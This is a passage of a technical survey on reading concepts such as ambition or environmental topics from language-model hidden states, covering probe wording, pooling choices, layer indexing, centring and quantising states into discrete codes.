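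The wording matters most for the probe at the last position. The team tried seven wrappers on governance with three of the models. With the bare sentence, this probe scored 82.6 per cent in Qwen-3-8B, 83.4 in Llama-3.1-8B and 83.0 in Gemma-4-31B-it. With the best definition, it scored 85.8, 87.4 and 87.8. The definition is the same for every sentence, so it can only make existing information easier to read. Averages over all positions were less sensitive to the wording, and their best and worst scores differed by 0.6 to 2.4 points.

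All three scores for the bare sentence are below TF-IDF's 85.6. The comparison is rough because TF-IDF had 1,600 training sentences in each round and these probes had 1,000. Still, a careless prompt could easily lower a probe's score by more than the best probe's 0.8-point lead on governance. The team also chose the prompt wording for the main results partly by its accuracy on the same 2,000 sentences, which makes the probes' scores a little higher than they would be on new sentences.

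### The four combinations with results

Most of the table of static embeddings and hidden states comes from these results. The figures for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy come from Llama-3-8B, with hidden states from layer 15. The environmental and social figures come from Qwen-3-8B, with the layers combined.

| | Average over all positions | Last position only |
|---|---|---|
| **Static token embeddings** | Ambition 87%; environmental and social not tested | All four Toronto concepts close to 50%; environmental and social not tested |
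| **Hidden states** | Ambition above the last position at most layers; environmental 94.2%, social 91.1% | Ambition 91%, investigation 90%, democracy 96%, envy 95%; environmental 95.1%, social 90.3% |

In the bottom row, the two studies disagree on the better choice. For ambition, averaging did better at most layers, though by less in the deeper ones. On the company sentences, Qwen-3-8B did better with the last position on environmental topics and with the average on social ones, by less than a point each time. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value of each coordinate over all positions, did about as well as the last position on environmental sentences (95.0 per cent) and best on social ones (92.2 per cent). Hazenoot and colleagues suggest that the environment is an easy topic, so the last position already summarizes the sentence well, while max pooling picks up the few strong signals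 in harder sentences. This explanation is still a guess because the differences are so small.

Only the left column shows what the model's computation adds, and it has one pair of entries, for ambition. Probes on averaged layer-0 vectors for the three sets of company sentences would add three more pairs. This would take very little work because the sentences and labels are public.

### Long texts

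Abdelwahab and colleagues accept that a bag of words does well on their short texts, but argue that it fails on longer ones. GPT-4o wrote 50 stories for each concept. Each story has three ten-sentence paragraphs that do not express the concept and two linking sentences that do. Using probes from the short texts, the team scored the hidden state at each word and the running mean of all hidden states up to it. Averaged over the stories, the hidden state's score for ambition rises above 0.5 in the linking sentences and falls below it in the paragraphs. The running mean's score does not show this pattern.

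From this, the team concludes that the model's computation is necessary to extract a concept from a long text. That doesn't follow, because both vectors come from layer 13, so the running mean fails even after thirteen layers of computation. The experiment shows that averaging over a long span hurts extraction, whatever is averaged. Testing static embeddings would require a running mean at layer 0, and neither the main text nor the appendix reports one.

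Some arithmetic shows why the running mean had little chance. A linear probe on an average gives the average of the scores at the single positions. Suppose $k$ of $n$ equally long sentences express the concept, positions in those sentences score $u$ on average and other positions score $v$. The score of the mean is then

$$S = v + \frac{k}{n}(u - v)$$

In the short texts, the concept is either present throughout or absent, so $k/n$ is roughly 1 or 0 and the probe's threshold should lie near the middle. In the stories, $k/n$ is 1/11 after the first linking sentence and 2/22 after the second, and it is never higher at the end of a sentence. At the end of a sentence, the averaged embedding is therefore at most about 9 per cent of the way from $v$ to $u$, and its score stays far below the threshold.

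It would be better to compare hidden states at single positions with static embeddings averaged over the current sentence only. Averaged static embeddings reach 87 per cent on texts of one to three sentences, so averaging them over a moving window might follow the stories quite well. Until someone tests this, the results on the stories don't show that following a concept through a text requires hidden states.

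The result for single positions also has weaknesses. The team reports only curves averaged over 50 stories and smoothed over ten words, not how often the probe is right in a particular story. They also chose the layer by comparing all layers on the same stories. The best layer in Llama was 13 for ambition, 7 for democracy, 10 for envy and 31 for investigation, so someone with a new concept would not know in advance which layer to use.

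Scores at single positions also show where a concept occurs, which is usually not what people want to know about a document. The last paragraph of every story is free of ambition and the average score there is below 0.5, so anyone who used only the final position would typically conclude that the whole story contains no ambition.

Averaging hidden states is the better choice for measuring how much of a text concerns a concept. Hazenoot and colleagues tested this with artificial paragraphs, each made by joining ten sentences, of which zero to ten were about the topic. They scored each paragraph with probes trained only on single sentences, then computed the rank correlation between the score and the number of sentences on the topic, which is 1 if the score always rises with the number. The correlation was between 0.82 and 0.93 across models and topics for averaged hidden states, and between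 0.61 and 0.89 for the pooling method that had done best on single sentences.

In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the last position reached a correlation of 0.70 on environmental paragraphs, while the average reached 0.90. Max pooling does worse than the average because one strongly worded sentence can set the largest values, and further sentences then change little. In Qwen-3-8B on governance, max pooling reached 0.61 and the average reached 0.82. Max pooling beat the average in only one of the twelve combinations, Qwen-3-14B on social topics, by 0.01.

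The formula explains why averaging fails on the stories but wins on the paragraphs. Each additional sentence on the topic raises $S$ by a tenth of the distance from $v$ to $u$, which is too little to cross a threshold near the middle but enough to put paragraphs in order. The formula also applies to the probe in the paragraph test, because the probe combines linear scores from the layers and outputs the result before converting it to a probability. However, the formula leaves out the effect of neighboring sentences on each other's hidden states.

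The formula isn't specific to hidden states. A score from averaged static embeddings would also rise with the share of sentences on the topic, and how well it ranked paragraphs would depend on how cleanly the embeddings separate single sentences. The test also can't separate the effect of the number of such sentences from that of their share, because all paragraphs in a comparison have the same length. In a collection of short and long reports, an average should follow the share rather than the number. The test paragraphs are also made of ten unrelated sentences, whereas in a real paragraph one sentence often depends on the one before.

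### The word and its context

None of these accuracies shows how much the word at a position contributes to its hidden state and how much the earlier words do. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, ran controls that help to separate the two. They asked whether different language models arrange concepts in the same way. They put about 300 words into six short prompts and took the hidden state at the inserted word. One prompt was neutral, and the other five drew attention to the word's category, sensory properties, typical situations, feelings or general knowledge.

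Two models have different coordinates and often different numbers of them, so one can't compare their vectors directly. Instead, the researchers computed a table for each model with the similarity of every word to every other word, and compared the tables. If $K$ and $L$ are the tables of two models, their measure, centered kernel alignment, is

$$\text{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

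Here HSIC measures how closely the entries of two tables vary together, so the ratio is much like a correlation. A value of 1 means that the same words are similar to the same degree in both models. Most pairs of models stayed above 0.7 at matching relative depths through most of their layers.

Such agreement could come from the words alone, so the researchers ran two controls. In the scrambled control, they pooled the words of all six prompts and randomly reassigned them to the same positions, which kept the vocabulary but removed the meaning. In the static control, they compared the language models with Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that learn one fixed vector per word from the words that appear near it. Agreement between language models on intact prompts was well above both controls, and the gap between intact and scrambled prompts grew in deeper layers.

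The researchers report a rank-biserial correlation above 0.82 for each comparison, which means that a value picked at random from the intact prompts is higher than one picked at random from a control at least 91 per cent of the time. They also report p-values below 0.0001, but these deserve less attention because the same models occur in many of the pairs, so the values are not independent.

The scrambled control is cleaner than the static one because it changes only the prompt, so the drop in agreement must come from the loss of a sensible context. The static control uses Word2Vec and GloVe, which ignore context but also differ from the language models in training texts and training method, and any of these differences could lower the agreement. Neither is the same as a language model's own layer 0. In the static control, agreement was highest for words with many close neighbors in Word2Vec,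 so fixed vectors resemble hidden states more in some parts of the vocabulary than in others.

Hu and colleagues also measured how far context moves a word by taking the difference between its hidden states in the neutral prompt and in each of the other prompts, for about 1,000 words. If a prompt moved every word by the same amount in the same direction, the differences between words would not change, and context would add little to a comparison. In four models, the typical angle between a word's movement and the average direction was roughly 40 to 50 degrees, judging from the reported spread. Words therefore moved partly together and partly in their own directions, which no fixed correction to a table of static embeddings could reproduce. Abstract words varied more in direction than concrete ones, with correlations between concreteness and deviation of −0.21 to −0.41.

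These results concern the arrangement of single words in short prompts. Higher agreement between models doesn't mean that a probe can detect ambition more accurately, and the results include no probe accuracy for any of the four combinations. But the same scrambling could be applied to the ambition texts, where the random tokens used by Abdelwahab and colleagues removed too much. Shuffling the words within each text would leave the accuracy from averaged embeddings at exactly 87 per cent. If new probes on Llama's hidden states still reached 91 per cent on the shuffled texts, their four-point lead would not depend on word order, and the model would only have made the information in the words easier to read. A drop would be harder to interpret, because shuffled text is unlike most of what the model saw in training.

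## Extracting hidden states: layer, position and pooling

Extracting hidden states means running the model on a text once and keeping vectors that it would normally discard. Take Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per position, and a batch of eight texts, the longest of which has 200 tokens. In shorthand, the procedure is:

```
ids, mask = tokenize(texts)            # 8 x 200 each; mask: 1 = real token, 0 = padding
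states = model(ids, mask, output_hidden_states=True).hidden_states

# 33 arrays, each 8 x 200 x 4096
H = states[15]                         # residual stream after layer 15
keep = mask, but 0 at the start-of-text token
mean = sum(H * keep) / sum(keep)       # sums run over positions; result 8 x 4096
last = H at each text's last real token               # 8 x 4096
centred = mean - average of "mean" over the training texts
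save(centred, with model, layer, prompt and pooling)
```

The call in the second line follows the Transformers library. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, it returns one array for the embeddings and one for the output of each layer, so a model with 32 layers gives 33 arrays.

At two bytes per number, all the hidden states of a 200-token text take up 54 megabytes, compared with 0.27 for one pooled vector per layer. Pooling before saving loses nothing if the plan is to apply a linear probe to the mean, because the probe's score on the mean vector equals the average of its scores at each position. But the highest score at any single position can't be recovered from a stored average, so it is worth keeping every position for at least a few layers if that score might be needed later.

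### Which vector is "layer 15"

Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, record the residual stream after each complete layer, when both the attention block and the feed-forward block have added their output. The state after layer 15 is also the state before layer 16, so recording before a layer instead of after it only shifts the index by one. A hook is a piece of code that copies a vector at a chosen point in the model. If it is attached to the attention block's output, it copies only what that block adds, without the static embedding or any earlier additions.

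The library counts the embeddings as index 0, so index 15 is the state after fifteen layers. Code that indexes only the layers usually also starts at 0, so its "layer 15" is the sixteenth layer. Confusing the two matters most at the start of the network, where a single layer raised the Toronto score for ambition at the last position by about 30 points. In GPT-2, index 0 also includes a position vector, so it is not exactly the static embedding.

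After the last layer, the model normalises the vector before turning it into next-token probabilities. In Llama, this step divides the vector by the root mean square of its values and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. Hugging Face warns that the last entry of the returned states doesn't always match the model's official final state, because some models normalise or process it further. In the forum post *Last layer hidden state*, a GPT-2 user who got 13 arrays from 12 layers asks whether the last one comes from before or after normalisation. One can check this for any model by using a hook to capture the last layer's output and comparing it with the last returned state. If the returned state is normalised, the final point in a plot of accuracy by layer is based on vectors scaled differently from those at earlier points.

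### Start tokens, padding and split words

Llama's tokenizer puts a start-of-text token in front of every text. Each token in Llama attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token's hidden state is the same whatever follows. *Getting the same embedding from llama 2 class token for any input* describes this problem, which arose from using position 0 as a summary of the sentence. Position 0 can serve that purpose in models like BERT because it can attend to the whole text.

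The hidden state at the first position is also unusually large. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) describes "massive activations", which are very large values in a few coordinates of the first token or of other tokens with little meaning. These values stay about the same size through the middle layers. The first token has them mostly because of its position. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary trigger them when they come first. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear transformation to it in every text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that after one particular layer, the first token's hidden state points in almost the same direction for any input.

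It is therefore best to keep the start token in the input and leave it out of the average. Without it, the first real word would take over the role, and its vector would probably lose much of its own meaning. Leaving the start token in the average causes a less obvious problem. Let $c$ be its fixed state and $\bar h$ the mean of the other $n$ positions. The average over all of them is

$$\frac{c + n\bar h}{n+1} = \bar h + \frac{c - \bar h}{n+1}$$

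Suppose the norm of $c$ is 200 times that of an ordinary hidden state. Its contribution to the average then has ten times the norm of an ordinary state in a 20-token text, but only the same norm as an ordinary state in a 200-token text. Centring can't remove this difference because it subtracts the same vector from every text. A probe could then appear to detect the concept when it is detecting the length of the text.

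Full stops and newlines can behave like first tokens, because many attention heads at these positions give most of their weight to the token itself. This is a problem for last-position pooling, since most texts end in a full stop. The last positions in the Toronto texts were often punctuation and still reached 91 per cent for ambition, so the effect can't erase all the information there. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that repeated tokens can also have vectors as large as the start token's, so a row of dashes in a report could distort an average. Printing the length of the vector at each position will reveal most of these cases.

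Padding lengthens the shorter texts in a batch. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes a mask that marks real tokens with 1 and padding with 0. If the padding is on the right, the last column of the array holds a real token only for the longest texts, so one has to use the mask to find each text's last real token. To check the extraction, one can run a text alone and then in a batch; the two vectors should agree apart from small rounding differences.

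A tokenizer may split the word being measured into several tokens. Schiekiera and colleagues average the states of all tokens whose characters overlap the word. Using only the last token's state would also be defensible, because the earlier tokens' states don't yet reflect the whole word. In an average over all the tokens in a text, a word split into three tokens counts three times.

### Bare text or a prompt

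A prompt can name the concept before or after the text. Anything after the text can't change the text's hidden states, so the concept has to come before the text to influence an average over its tokens. The last position can draw on the prompt in either order, and in the Leiden experiments it was also more sensitive than the average to the prompt's wording. Chat templates put markers around the user's message, so the last position may be part of the template rather than the text.

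Schiekiera and colleagues compared four contexts for extracting the meaning of a word. Using 5,000 common English nouns and eight chat models, they tested how well the hidden states matched each model's own judgments about which nouns are related. In each trial, the model saw one noun with up to 16 others and picked the two most closely related to it. Each noun had 313 trials, so that every other noun appeared with it once. The researchers then correlated the similarity of two nouns in these choices with their similarity in the hidden states, over 500,000 pairs.

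| Context in which the noun stood | Mean correlation over models and layers |
|---|---|
| Average over 50 sentences from the web | 0.35 |
| "What is the meaning of the word …?" | 0.43 |
| Instructions of the choice task | 0.46 |
| Instructions of a free-association task | 0.46 |

The team suggests that averaging over 50 sentences mixes senses and topics and so dilutes the word's own meaning. However, the models made their choices about isolated nouns, which favors the three prompts that also present the noun by itself. The prompts also agreed better with fastText (0.21 against 0.15), but fastText likewise gives each word a single vector regardless of context. The test therefore doesn't show that real sentences are a worse source for measuring a concept in running text.

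The context also changed where the match peaked, from about 30 per cent of the network's depth with the three prompts to about 72 per cent with the web sentences. A layer chosen with word prompts may therefore be too early for documents.

### Why the vectors need centring

The hidden states at a given layer share a large common component, so they aren't centered on zero and all point in roughly the same direction, a property known as anisotropy. Cosine similarity, the usual measure of how closely two directions agree, is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle, so anisotropy makes it high even for unrelated hidden states.

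Write each hidden state as $h_i = \mu + d_i$, where $\mu$ is the mean and $d_i$ is what sets this text apart. Suppose $\mu$ has length 3, each $d_i$ has length 1, and every $d_i$ is at right angles to $\mu$. Then

$$\cos(h_i, h_j) = \frac{9 + d_i \cdot d_j}{10}$$

Two unrelated texts, with $d_i \cdot d_j = 0$, have a similarity of 0.90, while two related texts, with $d_i \cdot d_j = 0.5$, have a similarity of 0.95. After removing $\mu$, the values are 0 and 0.5, and the difference is easy to see.

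Schiekiera and colleagues subtract the mean separately for each model, layer and context, and they repeated part of their analysis without this step. In that part, they predicted the hidden-state similarity of unseen word pairs from other measures, including fastText, other language models and the model's own choices. The predictions explained 50 per cent of the variance with raw states and 59 per cent with centred ones. Adding the choices explained an extra 0.4 percentage points of variance with raw states and 2.2 with centred ones. These results fit the view that the common component hides differences between words, but they don't prove that centred states hold more meaning, because centring also changes the similarities being predicted.

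Some methods don't need centring. A linear probe can absorb the mean into its constant, because $w \cdot (h - \mu) + b$ equals $w \cdot h + (b - w \cdot \mu)$, and centring doesn't change Euclidean distances between vectors. For methods that do need centring, the mean should come from the training texts only, so that the test texts don't affect it.

Centring also doesn't stop a high-variance coordinate from dominating the cosine. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and each of the other 4,095 has a standard deviation of 1, the first supplies $10{,}000 / 14{,}095$, or 71 per cent, of the typical squared length. The cosine then mostly reflects whether two texts fall on the same side of that coordinate's mean. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation in the training texts prevents this. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the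 Generated Tokens)*, instead clip extreme values at the 95th percentile and scale each vector to length 1.

### Last position, mean and maximum

The hidden state at the last position is computed from the whole text, but the model uses it to predict the next token. Ending the text with a question about the concept helps because the prediction then depends on the concept. Averaging hidden states across positions gives them all equal weight, including early ones computed from very little of the text.

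"Max pooling" can refer to two different procedures. The Leiden team took the largest value of each coordinate over all positions. The resulting vector can combine values from many positions and may not match the hidden state at any of them. It also depends on the arbitrary axes of the residual stream. The other procedure scores every position with the probe and keeps the highest score. This doesn't depend on the axes, and it identifies the position that produced the score.

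Whether the mean or the highest score works better depends on how the signal is spread across tokens. In the earlier dilution example, three of a text's 600 tokens stood out by twice the noise, and the mean classified about 55 per cent of such texts correctly. On the same assumptions, the highest score would classify about 60 per cent correctly. If the same total signal were concentrated in one token that stood out by six times the noise, the mean's accuracy would stay at about 55 per cent, because it depends only on the sum, but the highest score's would rise to about 98 per cent.

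In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) found that real concept signals look more like the second case. They scored each token by its dot product with a concept vector and compared tokens that people had labelled as part of the concept with tokens from samples without it. Most of the labelled tokens had scores similar to the others. In one set of images, even at the best depth, only about 40 per cent of them scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from samples without the concept. But most samples with the concept had at least one token that stood out clearly.

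The team's explanation involves attention heads that both look for a concept and write more of it. If $s_i$ is the score at position $i$, such a head changes it to

$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, s_j$$

where the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ grow with the product $\gamma s_i s_j$ and sum to one over $j$, and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants. Positions with high scores attend most to other high scores, so they gain most. Take ten positions, one with a score of 3, one with 2 and eight with 0, and set $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.2$. In one step, the gap between 3 and 2 grows by 18 per cent and the gap between 2 and 0 by 14 per cent. Over many layers, a few scores pull away from the rest, until attention settles on the extremes and the top scores even out again. The equation lets every position attend to every other, which Llama doesn't allow, and it doesn't explain where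 the first differences come from. The team did find heads of this kind for every concept in every model, and switching them off narrowed the gap more than switching off random heads.

The table shows how well different ways of combining the scores detect a concept in a whole text, using Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct on three text datasets. The measure is F1, which combines the share of positive answers that are correct and the share of texts containing the concept that were detected. It equals 1 if there are no errors.

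| | PERSUADE | El Capitan | GoEmotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Last position | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Mean over positions | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Separate vector for the whole text | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Asking the model | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Highest score | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

Goldberg and colleagues found that the last position did no better than a random one, while the Toronto team reached 91 per cent for ambition there. But Goldberg and colleagues applied the same concept vector at every position, whereas the Toronto team trained a probe specifically for the last one. The Goldberg result is therefore evidence only against using a general concept vector at the last position.

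The highest score could have performed best even if most labelled tokens carried a usable signal, so the team also varied the threshold. Detection was usually best when only the top 5 to 10 per cent of labelled tokens exceeded it. A lower threshold captured more genuine tokens but also too many false ones. The best threshold differed between concepts, and finding it requires labelled validation data.

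The false alarm rate also depends on the length of the text. Suppose each token in a text without the concept has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the other tokens. A text of $n$ tokens then gives a false alarm with probability $1 - 0.999^n$, which is 1.5 per cent for 15 tokens and 45 per cent for 600. With a threshold set on single sentences, nearly half of 600-token reports without ambition would be flagged as containing it.

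### Averaging over what the model writes next

The hidden states can also come from text that the model writes in response to a prompt. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions and asked it to imagine what each scene would look like. They took the final-layer states of the 128 tokens it generated and compared them with image vectors from DINOv2, a vision model, using a corrected version of centered kernel alignment. A high value means that captions lie close together when their images look alike.

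| Source of the vector | Alignment with the images |
|---|---|
| Mean over generated tokens | 0.41 |
| Largest value of each coordinate | 0.35 |
| Average weighted by attention | 0.29 |
| Best single generated position | 0.29 |
| Mean over the prompt | 0.18 |

The mean across positions beat every single position, even the best one chosen in hindsight. Mixing the first, middle and final thirds of the output also did better than any third alone, which suggests that different parts carry complementary information. Shuffling the pairing of captions and images removed the advantage, so it doesn't come from averaging itself.

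Averaging over the prompt brought no such gain in alignment, probably because hidden states at early positions contain no information about later tokens. In a retrieval test, however, the prompt average beat the last caption token. The test ranked all captions by similarity to a given one and recorded the rank of the first whose image was truly similar. The median rank was 7 for the generated average, 12 for the prompt average, 19 for the last caption token and 39 for the last generated token. The output stops after 128 tokens, often in mid-sentence, so the position of its last token is arbitrary.

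The gap between 0.41 and 0.18 probably overstates the advantage of generation, because Wang and colleagues use the final layer by default even though they report that prompt states are best at intermediate layers. The generated text also draws on the model's knowledge, which is sometimes wrong. For example, OLMo3, a second model, placed a Dublin power station in Ontario. When Qwen3 processed OLMo3's texts, averaging over more tokens first raised the alignment and then lowered it.

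Applying the same method to ambition would mean asking the model to discuss the text and averaging the hidden states over its discussion. This would measure the model's interpretation of the text, including anything it made up, and generating the discussion takes one step of computation per token rather than a single pass. Wang and colleagues didn't test this with concept labels.

Anyone measuring concept content from hidden states must also specify which states they mean. In the phrase "the crown", the model predicts "crown" from the state at "the", one position before the state at "crown". One reply in the forum thread *I analyzed hidden-state dynamics across 7 open-weight LLMs* describes an informal check on Qwen2.5-0.5B in which these two states were only moderately similar.

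### Presence, amount and location

To detect a concept in a sentence or two, either the last position or the mean works, as in the Leiden experiments, provided that the probe was trained on vectors pooled the same way. For a long text, the highest score works better, with a threshold set from texts of similar length. A compromise is to average within each sentence and take the highest sentence score. This cancels some of the noise at single tokens and still detects a single sentence that expresses the concept in a long report, which an average over the whole text could miss.

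The mean is the right choice for measuring how much of a concept a text contains, as in the Leiden test with mixed paragraphs, because the highest score hardly changes after the first sentence that strongly expresses the concept.

Locating a concept in a text requires a score at every position, without pooling over the text, as in the Toronto stories. The peaks show where the evidence is strongest, not how far the concept extends. The Pennsylvania team's website, DebugML, reports that in most samples fewer than one in five tokens in the labelled region scored high. A peak may also come slightly after the words responsible for it, because attention carries information forward. Goldberg and colleagues took their comparison tokens only from samples without the concept, to keep attention from carrying the concept into those tokens.

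## Turning hidden states into discrete codes

Researchers who want a result in bits often quantise the pooled vectors into discrete codes, then count how often each code occurs with each label. Without codes, they would have to estimate the density of the hidden states in 4,096 dimensions, and a few thousand texts are far too few for that. *Learning is Forgetting* adds that differential entropy, the continuous counterpart of entropy, is hard to interpret on its own because it has no lower bound and changes when the vectors are rescaled.

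The most obvious way to quantise a vector is to divide each coordinate's range into bins and use the list of bins as the code. Early studies of information in neural networks did this, but their networks had at most 12 neurons per layer, as Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) note in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*. With two bins per neuron, a 12-neuron layer has 4,096 possible codes. A hidden state of Llama-3-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so two bins per coordinate give $2^{4096}$ possible codes, a number with 1,234 digits.

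Nearly every one of the 11,854 ambition texts of Abdelwahab and colleagues would then have its own cell. Each code would occur with only one label, so the count would give the full 1 bit of information about ambition. Labels assigned by coin toss would also give 1 bit, so the result is worthless. Dropping most of the coordinates hardly helps, because even 14 of them give 16,384 cells, more than there are texts. For the method to be usable, there must be few enough codes that each occurs many times.

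### The same texts under different codebooks

Suppose 100 texts express ambition and 100 don't, and a codebook assigns each text one of two codes. The first code contains 80 of the texts that express ambition and 20 of the others, and the second contains the remaining 20 and 80. The label has an entropy of 1 bit overall and 0.722 bits within either code, so knowing the code provides $1 - 0.722 = 0.278$ bits of information about the label.

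A finer codebook splits each code in two:

| Code | Ambitious texts | Other texts | Entropy of the label within the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| First code, part 1 | 60 | 5 | 0.391 bits |
| First code, part 2 | 20 | 15 | 0.985 bits |
| Second code, part 1 | 15 | 20 | 0.985 bits |
| Second code, part 2 | 5 | 60 | 0.391 bits |

The two clear-cut codes hold 130 of the 200 texts and the two doubtful ones hold 70, so the information is

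$$I = 1 - \left(\tfrac{130}{200}\times 0.391 + \tfrac{70}{200}\times 0.985\right) = 0.401 \text{ bits}$$

The hidden states and labels are the same as before. Under both codebooks, guessing the more common label within each code is right for 160 of the 200 texts, so accuracy stays at 80 per cent. The information rises by 44 per cent because we can now tell from the code which guesses are more likely to be right.

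The number of codes doesn't determine the result either. Merging the two clear-cut codes gives one code with 65 texts of each kind, and merging the two doubtful ones gives another with 35 of each. This codebook also has two codes, but it provides no information about ambition.

Splitting codes further never lowers the estimated information, because each finer code determines the coarser one. With 200 codes, one per text, the estimate reaches 1 bit whatever the labels are. If the true frequencies were known, the information in the codes would be a lower bound on the information in the hidden states, as with a probe's output. But estimates from small samples tend to be too high, so they may exceed the information in the hidden states. A figure such as 0.401 bits therefore depends on the codebook as well as the model.

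### Thresholds

A linear probe with a cutoff is already a quantiser with two codes, "present" and "absent". A cutoff works the same way on any feature, meaning any number computed from the hidden state, such as its coordinate along some direction. Each text gets one yes/no answer.

The main drawback of a yes-or-no answer is that it can convey only a little information. The limit is the feature's entropy, which is 1 bit for a feature that is on in half the texts but only 0.14 bits for one that is on in 2 per cent of them. Moving the threshold changes this limit, but also changes which texts count as positive.

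An informal experiment on GPT-2 small shows which concepts suit on/off features. It grew out of condensation, a theory that scores a set of concepts by how many bits one must read to answer questions about the data. The features came from a sparse autoencoder (a network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions out of a large set), principal component analysis and, as a control, a set of random directions. The experimenter turned every feature into an on/off answer, kept the most informative ones and used the score to choose the threshold. On artificial data with planted yes/no concepts, each present 15 per cent of the time, the autoencoder's features scored best with a threshold at exactly 15 per cent.

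On 50,000 eight-word openings of children's stories, the autoencoder did better than principal components, which did better than random directions. The autoencoder's top feature responded to "once upon a time there was a", a phrase that is either present or absent in an opening.

The ranking changed when the concept had many values, and principal components clearly did best. Each prompt had five random words from a pool of 50, followed by a repeat of the first, and the shared concept was which word came first. The autoencoder's top four features each stood for a single word, such as "gym" or "pen", and were each on for about 2 per cent of the prompts, while the top four principal components were each on for roughly 20 per cent.

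Identifying one of 50 equally likely words takes 5.64 bits. Four single-word features provide only 0.56 bits, because the other 46 words all share the same code. Four features that are each on for a fifth of the words can provide up to $4 \times 0.72 = 2.89$ bits, even though none of them picks out a particular word. The lead of principal components shrank when the pool had only eight words.

One person ran this experiment on very short texts and warns that the size of the differences depends on how the score is weighted, although the rankings held up. Still, the lesson for ambition is that one threshold may be enough to record whether a text expresses it, but not how strongly, or which of 50 topics the text covers.

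### Signs of the coordinates

Cutting every coordinate at zero turns a hidden state into a list of 4,096 plus and minus signs. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, treat a concept as a set of coordinates that agree in sign. They read each coordinate separately, which avoids having to handle $2^{4096}$ possible sign patterns, and their method needs no training or labels. They report finding tens to hundreds of thousands of concepts per model. Concepts were detectable within the first few layers, with an AUC above 0.9 in every model family they tested. When they set all magnitudes to 1 and kept only the signs, the models retained 56 to 94 per cent of their top-5 accuracy at predicting the next token.

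Signs summarise hidden states surprisingly well, but this doesn't establish that each coordinate has its own meaning. If one applies the same random rotation to two vectors, the share of coordinates where their signs differ is expected to equal the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. For vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.9, this is about 14 per cent. A long list of signs thus preserves angles even when the axes are arbitrary. Taking signs after a random rotation would be a good control, because it should remove any advantage of the model's own axes.

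Nalagatla and colleagues also state that the coordinates carry almost no shared information. That may be true over general text, where any one concept is rare, but it can't be true of the coordinates that track ambition in a balanced set of texts. Suppose four signs each match the ambition label 80 per cent of the time. Each provides 0.278 bits, so four independent signs would together provide at least 1.11 bits. The label has only 1 bit, so the signs must share information, and adding up the information from single coordinates would overstate the total.

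Zero can also be a poor place to cut. Hidden states share a large common component, so some coordinates may have the same sign in nearly every text, which makes those signs of little use for telling texts apart. Subtracting the mean first puts the cut closer to the middle of each coordinate's range.

### Clusters

With clustering, we choose the number of codes directly. The k-means algorithm starts with $k$ centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters barely change. The code for a hidden state is the index of its cluster.

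Voita and colleagues used this method in 2019 to track information through small transformers with 512-dimensional hidden states. They trained the same architecture on the same data for three tasks: predicting the next word, filling in masked words and translating. They then collected the hidden states for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and grouped these states into 10,000 clusters, about 500 per cluster. At each layer, they computed the mutual information between the cluster and the token at that position.

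In the next-word model, information about the current token fell from layer to layer, while information about the next token rose. In the translation model, information about the current token fell much less. In the masked-word model, it first fell and then recovered in the top two layers, where the model has to reproduce the word.

Such a recovery is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which applies to all the positions in a layer together. A single position can regain information from other positions through attention, so information about ambition at the last position can also rise from one layer to the next.

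The team considered it difficult to estimate mutual information directly in so many dimensions and used other methods for most of the paper. The problem is worse with less data. Ten thousand clusters would leave about one ambition text in each, and keeping 500 texts per cluster would allow only 24 clusters.

A more basic problem is that k-means groups texts by whatever makes their vectors differ most. Suppose subject matter moves the hidden states along one coordinate with a standard deviation of 10. On another coordinate, unambitious texts centre on −1 and ambitious ones on +1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A probe that reads the second coordinate classifies about 98 per cent of the texts correctly. But k-means with two clusters splits the texts along the first coordinate, because that reduces the distances within clusters most. Each cluster then holds about as many ambitious texts as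 unambitious ones, so the codes provide almost no information about ambition. A low score for clusters can therefore mean that the concept accounts for little of the variation, even when a probe can read it easily.

Clustering a large model's hidden states also takes a lot of computation. *Learning is Forgetting* considers the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which has 64 layers. Following it through 150 training checkpoints would take 9,600 clusterings in 5,120 dimensions, one for each layer at each checkpoint. The model would also have to process the texts twice, once to find the cluster centres and once to assign the codes.

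### Learned codebooks

Instead of clustering the hidden states as they are, one can train a network to find codes from which it can rebuild them. The standard design is the vector-quantised variational autoencoder, or VQ-VAE. An encoder $E$ turns the hidden state $h$ into a shorter vector, the quantiser picks the nearest of $K$ codebook vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$, and a decoder $D$ tries to restore the original from that vector alone:

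$$k^* = \arg\min_k \lVert E(h) - e_k \rVert^2, \qquad \hat h = D(e_{k^*})$$

Training reduces the difference between $h$ and $\hat h$ and pulls the encoder's output and the chosen codebook vector together. Picking the nearest vector is a discontinuous step with no useful gradient, so training passes the gradient from the decoder straight to the encoder as if that step were not there. The resulting code is the number $k^*$.

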